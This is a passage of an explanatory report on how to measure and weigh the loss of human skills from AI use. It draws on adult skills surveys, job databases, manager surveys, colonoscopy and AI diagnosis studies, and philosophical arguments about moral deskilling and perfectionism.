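Researchers could instead compare people who already use AI with people who have chosen not to, but such groups usually differ in other ways, as they did in the fractions experiment. AI can seem to improve skills if its users are curious programmers who would have improved anyway, or to harm them if its users are students who turned to it because they were struggling. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age and earlier test scores, but they rarely have a good measure of curiosity.

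AI also affects people who never use it. A trainee who avoids it may still get less practice because her manager now gives the simple work to an AI agent, and a programmer who looks for answers on Stack Overflow will find fewer new ones. If AI leads a whole profession to hire fewer beginners, that affects both the AI users and the non-users in a trial, so comparing them won't reveal the loss. Even a perfect trial would estimate only the effect of using AI in a society where others use it, which is just part of net skill change.

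### Skills that nobody tested before

New skills cause a different problem because there are no earlier scores to compare them with. Nobody in 2019 tested how well programmers could direct a team of AI agents. If researchers assumed that everyone would score zero without AI, they would have to count all of the skill as a gain, including knowledge of one product's quirks that will be useless when the company replaces that product.

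Testing how well someone directs AI agents also makes little sense after taking the agents away. Researchers could test the parts of the job that people can do alone, for example by asking programmers to find errors planted in AI-written code, as Oertel and colleagues did. Older programmers learned to find errors long before AI, so a test of this skill could have an earlier baseline if somebody had kept the scores.

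### The Survey of Adult Skills

The Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs about once a decade, is the best existing measure of what adults can do unaided. The second survey tested around 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024). Participants take the test on a tablet while an interviewer supervises, so they would find it hard to consult a chatbot unnoticed. The survey also includes people who left education long ago, whom many AI trials leave out.

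The second PIAAC survey of adult skills came slightly too early to show much about generative AI. *Program for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC) Cycle II*, a planning document, scheduled the testing for September 2022 to April 2023, and ChatGPT came out partway through. The results therefore roughly show adult skills just before people began using such tools widely.

The surveys also show that skills were already changing. The OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares the 27 countries and economies that took part in both surveys. Literacy fell in 11 of them and rose in only two, Finland and Denmark, while numeracy rose in eight and fell in seven. In Korea, literacy fell by 23 points. If it falls by another 23 before the next survey, the old trend could simply be continuing, without any effect from AI.

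Changes in the test and the population make surveys harder to compare. The OECD adjusts for changes in age, sex and immigration, and it repeats many questions so that it can put scores from both surveys on one scale. It couldn't do this for problem solving, because the second survey tested a different kind.

The next full round of PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, isn't due until the early 2030s. *The Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* mentions another round planned for 2024 to 2029, but the later rounds of the first survey mostly added new countries. PIAAC also tests general abilities such as reading and arithmetic, so a doctor's scores could stay excellent while she gets worse at spotting adenomas.

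The most promising use of skills tests may be to test the same people again. Germany has already done this once, before generative AI. Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2024), in *Age and Cognitive Skills*, analysed the results of 3,263 Germans who took the same kind of test twice, about three and a half years apart. On average, skills rose until people were in their forties, then fell slightly in literacy and more steeply in numeracy. Skills didn't fall among people who used them more than average at work and at home. This fits the idea that practice preserves skill, although people who read and calculate a lot may differ in other ways.

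Hanushek and colleagues also had to correct for regression to the mean, the effect that may explain why detection fell furthest at the best Polish centres. Their correction is

corrected change = second score − first score + (1 − r) × (first score − average score)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose the average is 270, r is 0.8, and someone's score rises from 240 to 246. The correction is 0.2 × (−30), or −6, so the best estimate is that her skill hasn't changed. Any study that retests people after they start using AI needs something similar, or it may conclude that AI helps the weak and harms the strong when it does neither.

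Countries could retest the people who took PIAAC in 2022 and 2023. This would show how much their skills had changed since generative AI arrived, though not how much they would have changed without it. Some people would refuse or be impossible to find. Germany retested only 61% of its original participants.

### Supervised examinations

Schools and universities already hold supervised examinations, which can measure unassisted performance at little extra cost. Researchers using supervised tests on ALEKS found that students had apparently learned less even as their unsupervised scores rose. But examinations cover only people who are still studying, usually test them soon after the course ends, and are hard to compare from year to year if the questions or marking standards change.

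The gap between coursework and examination marks can reflect more than students' reliance on AI. Fan used this gap to measure reliance among 181 university students and found that they did much better on assignments, where AI was available, than in supervised examinations without it. But the assignments and examinations also differed in format, timing and stakes, and students often did better on coursework even before AI. To isolate the effect of AI, teachers would have to set matching problems under both conditions.

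Marks also depend on who gives them. Fan cites research in which a teacher's past grading predicted a student's mark much better than the answer alone did. Teachers are also handing some marking to AI. In an Anthropic report that Fan cites, nearly half of educators' conversations about assessment involved automating it. Automation may make marking more consistent, but it gives the teacher less chance to notice that a student doesn't understand the work.

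### Databases of job requirements

O*NET, the American database that many studies of AI and jobs rely on, describes what jobs require, not what people can do, so it can't supply x or x⁰. It is also a flawed record of job requirements.

The parts of the O*NET database that rely on surveys change slowly. *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* lists 78 occupations that O*NET updated in August 2025 with information from workers and occupational experts, and between 80 and 101 in each of the previous three years. At that rate, covering all 923 occupations would take more than ten years. O*NET's summary of updates counts all 923 as updated in 2025, but that count includes smaller changes from other sources, such as job advertisements and ratings produced partly by AI.

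Some apparent changes in work are changes in O*NET's rules. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, the 2024 edition raised the minimum relevance rating for keeping a task from 10% to 25%. This affected 466 tasks in 228 occupations whose ratings O*NET hadn't otherwise updated that year. A researcher comparing two editions could easily mistake the missing tasks for work that machines had taken over. A more recent edition also changed its ratings of how much preparation 325 occupations need, using a new four-level scale.

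O*NET is still useful despite these problems because it is one of the few sources that describe almost every occupation in the same terms. Cantarella and colleagues needed such a source for their study of job requirements since 2011.

### Surveys of managers

Asking managers about changes in skill seems reasonable because they see people work every day. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026), from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), reports that half of 70 senior leaders had observed deskilling in their organisations. More than 60% expected it to become a serious threat within three to five years.

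BCG's survey had only 70 answers, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. More importantly, BCG asked for opinions and didn't test anyone's skills. A leader who sees staff accept a weak AI analysis can't easily tell whether they have lost the ability to criticise it or are just in a hurry. She may also have no record of how well they criticised analyses five years ago.

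*AI training may be weakening workers' human skills* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a larger survey by General Assembly of 510 managers responsible for staff and training, 52% of whom thought AI was degrading skills such as communication, conflict resolution and collaboration. The BCG leaders, by contrast, rated empathy, active listening and social influence among the skills least at risk, and worried more about judgement and analysis. The surveys didn't ask about exactly the same skills, but their differing results are a reason to doubt that managers can reliably tell which skills are declining.

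Both companies have something to gain from the worry. BCG sells advice on how to organise work, and its article recommends six strategies for preventing deskilling. Business Wire describes General Assembly as a "tech and AI training company". These interests may have influenced what each company asked and which answers it publicised, though this doesn't mean that either invented its results.

Such figures can look stronger once researchers repeat them. Singh and colleagues cite the BCG survey immediately after the trial with Turkish pupils and the Polish colonoscopy study, although only those two tested what people could do. In a wider BCG survey of workers, *AI Reshaping Jobs Faster Than Companies Reshaping Work* (2026), 72% said AI had considerably changed the skills expected of them, which is evidence of what people think their jobs require rather than what they can do.

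Managers are a better source on what their own organisations do. Only one in ten companies in BCG's study had a company-wide strategy or specific projects to address deskilling, and a third had never explicitly discussed it. In General Assembly's survey, 36% of managers counted course completions among their main measures of success, and 26% said it was a major challenge to tell whether people who had completed an AI course were competent. Many employers would apparently struggle to report a change in skill.

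### A measurement programme

A national statistics office or a group of universities could measure much of what is missing. It would have to choose which skills to test, such as reading a scan, finding a fault in a program or drafting a contract, along with general abilities like those tested in PIAAC. Each year it would test a sample of people in the relevant jobs and courses, without letting them use AI. Keeping some problems secret and reusing them would make the results comparable from year to year. Including problems that AI often gets wrong would help detect mis-skilling.

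Some employers already set aside time when they could measure how well their staff work without AI. Goel and colleagues describe an Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of every month, with case studies and other exercises. If the bank gave its staff comparable problems every few months and kept the scores, it would know more about their unaided skill than almost any other employer does.

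The programme would also need to retest people weeks or months after they learned something. It could give experienced people a short refresher and test them again, which would help to distinguish a faded skill from a lost one. Some questions should be new to the participants. A claims handler who learned to settle storm claims with AI could try a flood claim alone, to see whether she had learned the principles or only remembered the answers.

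The best way to learn what causes the differences is to vary the tool at random. Fan proposes giving people the same AI model in four forms: one that supplies answers, one that gives hints, one that comments on the person's attempt and one that evaluates it. Beginners and experts should both take part, because a form that helps one group may not help the other. Nobody would have to give up AI, so recruiting people should be easier than it was for METR. The results would show which form leaves people most able to work unaided, but not whether they would be better off without AI.

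Several AI companies offer study modes and could already have tested whether students learn more with them, but as of mid-2026 Fan had found no published evaluation of this.

To find out how people use each form, researchers would ask participants for permission to link their AI conversations to their test scores. They could then record whether the participant or the AI did the planning, writing, checking and correcting in each conversation. Fan expects the effects in ordinary use to be only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the study would need thousands of participants. The linked data alone wouldn't prove that a way of using AI caused a change in skill, but they could show whether the patterns from small trials also appear among ordinary users.

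Estimating x⁰ would remain the hardest part. An employer introducing a new tool gradually could choose at random which teams get it first and test everyone before and after. The later teams would provide a comparison for a few months, at least for that tool. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay to persuade people to follow the experiment's rules. Neither approach can recreate a society without AI, but both could measure the effect of a particular tool over a particular period, which is often what an employer or a school needs to know to make a decision.

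People would also need to trust the programme. Fan recommends that students be free to refuse without any effect on their grades, that researchers rather than teachers control the data and delete it after a set time, and that nobody use the results for important decisions about individuals. Workers would need at least as much protection, because someone could lose her job if a test showed that she couldn't do it without AI. If the people who have lost the most skill refuse to take part, the programme will underestimate the loss. Researchers could check for this by comparing the ages, experience and jobs of people who refuse and people who agree, but they still wouldn't know how those who refused would have scored.

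## How to weigh skills gained against skills lost

Weighing skills gained against skills lost requires deciding how much each one counts, even if every gain and loss could be measured. Governments and employers already make such decisions, usually without writing them down, when they choose what to teach and what to leave to machines. They can value a skill for several reasons, which often conflict.

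### Why a skill might matter

Take a doctor's ability to find growths in the bowel without AI.

| Reason to value it | Why it might count for a lot | Why it might count for little |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | Hospitals pay more for doctors who have it | Less skilled doctors do as well with AI |
| Results for patients | She finds growths that could become cancer | AI finds them just as reliably |
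| Reserve | She can carry on when the AI is unavailable | The AI rarely fails, or patients can safely wait |
| Further learning | Looking carefully teaches her which growths are dangerous | She can learn that in another way |
| Worth to the doctor | She values being able to do something difficult | She would rather be good at something else |

Adding what hospitals pay for a skill to its benefit for patients would count some of that benefit twice, since hospitals pay for the skill partly because it helps patients. The total also wouldn't show who gains and who loses.

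A skill's value for further learning is easy to miss because it appears later, as part of a different skill. For a claims handler who once filed letters, for example, the value of filing was whatever it taught her that she wouldn't have learned otherwise. If a two-day course would have taught her the same thing, filing was worth little more than the price of the course.

Some skills are better foundations than others. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish knowing facts from understanding how they are related. Someone can memorise facts about the collapse of the Byzantine Empire without understanding why Constantinople fell. People who understand why something is so can apply that understanding to new cases, so practice that builds it is likely to stay useful when the work changes.

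### What wages leave out

Wages are the most convenient way to weight skills, because they measure a surgeon's skill and a plumber's in the same unit. They work fairly well for skills that people use every day and that mainly benefit the employer or a paying customer, but badly for skills kept in reserve and skills that protect other people.

Suppose a water company has an engineer who can run the pumps by hand when the control system fails, which happens once every 20 years on average. Without her, each failure would cost the town $2 million, and the company would bear $300,000 of that. Her skill is worth $100,000 a year to the town but $15,000 a year to the company. If keeping her in practice costs $40,000 a year, the company will let her skill lapse. A tally based on wages would show almost no loss. If a regulator made the company pay for all the damage, the company would have a reason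 to keep her in practice and pay her more.

Pay can also fail to reflect the benefit that the employer does receive. Singh and colleagues point out that firms often set pay by salary band and by what other firms offer for similar roles. Two engineers in the same band may earn the same even if only one of them could manage without AI.

Wages also depend on how many other people have the skill. Suppose 1,000 people can repair a machine and each earns an extra $5,000 a year for it, or $5 million in total. If 950 of them lose the skill, the remaining 50 might charge an extra $120,000 each, or $6 million in total. Valuing the skill by these wages would show a gain, even though 95% of the people who could do the repair no longer can. Conversely, when AI lets beginners build web pages, professional programmers may lose pay without losing any ability.

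### When AI is available only some of the time

Reserve value is easier to calculate from results than from wages. Let b be how well people performed before AI, a how well they perform with it, and e how well they perform unaided after getting used to it. If AI is available for a share p of cases, average performance is

p × a + (1 − p) × e

If a is greater than b, this average is better than b when

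p > (b − e) ÷ (a − e)

In the Polish colonoscopy study, b was 28.4% and e was 22.4%. If AI caused the whole fall, which is uncertain, and raises detection by a fifth to 34.1% when it is on, patients as a group gain when AI is available for more than 6.0 ÷ 11.7, or about 51%, of colonoscopies. AI was on for about 53% of patients in the study's second period. At the assumed rate, doctors would have found adenomas in 28.6% of all patients in that period, almost the same as the 28.4% before AI.

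The answer changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of cases for which AI must be available |
|---|---|
| Unaided detection falls by 6 points | More than 51% |
| It falls by 1.6 points, the low end of the Polish estimate | More than 22% |
| It falls by 10.5 points, the high end | More than 65% |
| It doesn't fall (e = b) | Any share gives a gain |
| Doctors can no longer find anything unaided (e = 0) | More than 83% |
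| Unaided detection falls and AI adds nothing (a = b) | 100%, just to avoid a loss |

The gain of a fifth is an assumption, and the Polish doctors did not achieve it. Even with AI on, they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it. If AI caused that fall too, it would have been a net loss even if the doctors had kept it on for every patient.

Where AI does improve results, the formula is surprisingly favourable to it. Even if doctors lost the skill completely, patients would be better off on average as long as AI was available for more than 83% of colonoscopies, and most hospital equipment works far more often than that. The case for a reserve skill therefore depends mainly on whether failures happen when the stakes are unusually high. If each case without AI matters k times as much as a case with it, the condition becomes

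p > k × (b − e) ÷ [(a − b) + k × (b − e)]

With the first set of figures and k = 10, AI must be available for more than 91% of cases. For colonoscopy, k is probably low, because most patients can wait a few days until the system works again. It would be much higher for a pilot whose instruments fail in a storm, or if one fault disabled the same AI in every hospital at once.

These calculations treat e as fixed, but it will probably fall as people get less practice and as those who trained before AI retire. They also set b to performance before AI, which is too low if people would have improved without AI.

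### When AI outperforms the experts

AI tools for colonoscopy help a doctor examine the colon, while newer systems can work through a whole diagnosis, sometimes better than a doctor can. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for one such system, MAI-DxO. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and updates its hypotheses as the answers come in.

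Microsoft tested its AI diagnostic system on 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a set of more typical emergency cases. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the results.

| | MAI-DxO | Doctors with textbooks and the internet | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%. The cases were simulations, so the study doesn't show whether patients would recover more often. Microsoft also had the doctors work alone, and teams of specialists would probably have done better on the complex cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another study, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on the records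 of real emergency patients. For one patient, the model correctly identified lupus, an autoimmune disease, as the likely cause of the symptoms.

Doctors depended on tools before AI. Textbooks and the internet raised their accuracy on the complex cases from 22% to 36%, and few patients would want a doctor who tried to keep their skills sharp by refusing to look things up.

Suppose doctors came to rely on MAI-DxO so heavily that they could no longer diagnose any of these cases themselves. If its scores held up in hospitals, patients with complex conditions would still get more correct diagnoses than before, as long as the system was available for more than 43% of them (36 ÷ 83). For the emergency cases, the threshold is 59% (47 ÷ 80), although those patients may be unable to wait out an outage. By this measure, unaided skill matters less as AI improves.

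MAI-DxO was wrong in 17% of the complex cases, and a doctor who could catch those errors would be valuable. But if she reviews 100 of its diagnoses, she may overrule some of the 83 right ones as well as correct some of the 17 wrong ones. She increases the number of correct diagnoses only if she is more than about five times as likely to correct a wrong one as to spoil a right one (83 ÷ 17). If the AI were right 95% of the time, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely. A doctor who always preferred her own answer would lower the share of correct diagnoses to 36%. A doctor who disagrees with the AI can do less damage by ordering another test than by overruling it.

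Experiments suggest that people often get this wrong. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Singh and colleagues, found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone, especially when the AI is the stronger. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model didn't improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. Keeping people alert may also get more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. Bastani and Cachon, also cited by Singh and colleagues, argue that when an AI rarely fails, paying people to stay vigilant can cost so much that a firm may prefer a less reliable one.

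People who check a machine's decisions also need practice making such decisions themselves. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, considers a system that detects a cyberattack and asks a person to approve a counterattack. Vallor argues that nobody is fit to overrule such decisions without having made many similar ones and had experts correct their mistakes. If the machine always decides first, it is unclear where anyone would get this practice. It is easier to provide in medicine, because a biopsy or the later course of a disease often reveals the correct diagnosis. A hospital could have trainees diagnose old cases unaided and then show them what the patients turned out to have.

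As AI overtakes experts, most doctors' unaided skill will probably matter less, but the skill of a few very good ones could matter more. They will catch fewer errors in each hospital as the AI improves, but if thousands of hospitals use the same system, one doctor who notices that it keeps missing a particular disease could help patients in all of them. Employers may stop supporting such experts too early, though, since Vallor's chapter *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) warns that even the "semblance" of machine expertise can look like an attractive substitute for human expertise.

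### Skills worth having for their own sake

Vallor also thinks some skills are worth keeping even if nobody needs them. People regret the decline of handicrafts, even though factories make similar goods, because they think it is good to be able to make beautiful and useful things. Vallor believes this applies much more strongly to moral skills, such as judging when force is justified, and calls their loss "moral deskilling".

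On this view, people become honest or compassionate through practice, much as they learn a craft. People with moral skill may not use it, but without it even people with good intentions will often act badly. Soldiers who no longer decide whom to attack, or when, lose the practice that develops this skill. Vallor grants for the sake of argument that armed robots might make far fewer mistakes than the best soldiers, but still thinks people would lose something important by handing these decisions over.

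Part of this loss is practical. If nobody in the chain of command has moral expertise, sound rules of engagement may not prevent a disaster, so moral judgement is also a reserve skill. The rest of the argument is harder to accept if robots would kill fewer bystanders, because an army that let soldiers decide for the sake of their character would then be sacrificing some people to improve others. Vallor accepts that fewer civilian deaths must count, and suggests automating only the decisions that people make very badly. For other decisions, AI could give soldiers better information about the battlefield and feedback on their choices.

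In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) criticizes Vallor for treating military virtue as its own kind of moral thinking, which Hovd finds psychologically implausible. If Hovd is right, soldiers might keep much of their moral skill by using it outside their military work.

Landes and colleagues doubt that other gains can make up for losing moral skill. They regard map reading as useful only for getting somewhere, so someone who loses it may be better off overall if they learn to use digital devices well. But they consider the ability to judge right and wrong part of being human, and think that becoming a better cook or driver can't compensate for losing it. They quote Vallor (2015), who writes that we would be "diminished as creatures" if we couldn't act justly without machines.

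That is plausible for a complete loss but strange for small ones, because no improvement in medicine, however large, could then justify making people very slightly worse at moral reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) describes a similar problem with giving the best things absolute priority. Seeing a Picasso might be better than seeing a Braque, but not infinitely better. Setting a minimum level for moral skill makes more sense than giving it infinite weight. People could then weigh losses that stay above the minimum against other gains.

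Philosophers called perfectionists extend this concern well beyond moral skill. They believe certain activities and achievements make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. In one traditional version, quoted in Gilabert's *Perfectionism and Dignity*, developing and exercising human capacities is good for people. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) lists knowledge, moral virtue and the achievement of difficult goals among the goods perfectionists have favoured. On this view, a student who gets a perfect proof from AI misses the achievement of working it out herself, even if she is delighted with the proof.

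Perfectionists needn't want people to keep every skill, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one person may do best to concentrate on art and another on science or athletics. A programmer who stops writing code and learns the cello may therefore be no worse off. Some goods, such as friendship and understanding, may not be comparable at all. If some skills are like this, more study wouldn't reveal their exact relative weights, because there would be none.

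Others reply that people should decide for themselves which abilities to cultivate. Many liberal philosophers think governments shouldn't base policy on ideas of the good life that reasonable people dispute. Perfectionists answer that some valuable ways of living won't survive without public support. But many perfectionists accept that people usually have to develop their abilities themselves, which may allow a compromise. A government can't make someone a good cellist, but it can pay for music teachers. It could likewise fund courses in drawing or mental arithmetic without trying to stop anyone from using AI.

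Letting individuals decide which skills to give up works best for adults who already have those skills and use them mainly for themselves. A child who has never written an essay unaided can't know what she would be giving up. A surgeon's choice affects her patients, so they have a claim to her skill even if she doesn't enjoy practising it.

### Who gains and who loses

Benefits to one group don't undo harm to another, even if the average rises. Suppose 80% of a country's patients live in cities, and its doctors get used to AI in city hospitals but also work in rural clinics that don't have it. With the earlier colonoscopy figures, detection rises from 28.4% to 34.1% in the cities and falls to 22.4% in the countryside. The national average rises to 31.8%, but rural patients are worse off than they were before AI. The country could help them by supplying the clinics with AI, or by keeping enough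 doctors practiced at working without it to staff the clinics.

The total also depends on whose gains and losses count most. Suppose AI raises an experienced lawyer's unaided score from 80 to 85 and lowers two juniors' scores from 40 to 37 each. The firm has lost one point of skill if every point counts equally, but gained four if points gained or lost by highly skilled people count double. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes perfectionists who would favour the second method because they think great achievements deserve extra weight, and others who think that going from 9 to 10 is worth as much as going from 99 to 100. Someone who cares most about the least skilled would give extra weight to the juniors' losses instead.

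Weighing gains against losses is harder when they fall on people of different ages. Suppose AI makes a 50-year-old translator's skill almost worthless to employers, while helping several 20-year-olds learn languages they would never otherwise have tried. The country may have more language skill, but the translator is no better off. Economists sometimes count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. That helps her only if somebody actually pays her, and even then money may not replace the satisfaction of being good at her job.

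She also has less time to recover. Suppose retraining costs $80,000 in fees and lost pay, and then raises earnings by $5,000 a year. A 25-year-old with 40 working years left would earn an extra $200,000, while the translator, with 15 years left, would earn an extra $75,000, which is $5,000 less than the retraining cost. Offering everyone the same course would be nominally equal treatment but of little use to her.

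So far, though, younger people may be losing out. Employment has fallen among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, and junior patent lawyers learned less from using AI, on average, than senior ones did. If AI is responsible for both, a gain to people in their fifties doesn't make up for a 22-year-old's lost chance to learn. She may not know what she missed, because she never had the skill.

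The people who decide to use AI often bear little of the loss. When an employer lets a worker's skills fade, much of the loss falls on her and her later employers, and perhaps on patients or customers many years from now, who have no say in the decision. A government could make up for some of this by taxing part of the savings from AI and spending the revenue on the people who lose most. That might mean paid time for a junior lawyer to practise under supervision, or an income for the translator until she retires.
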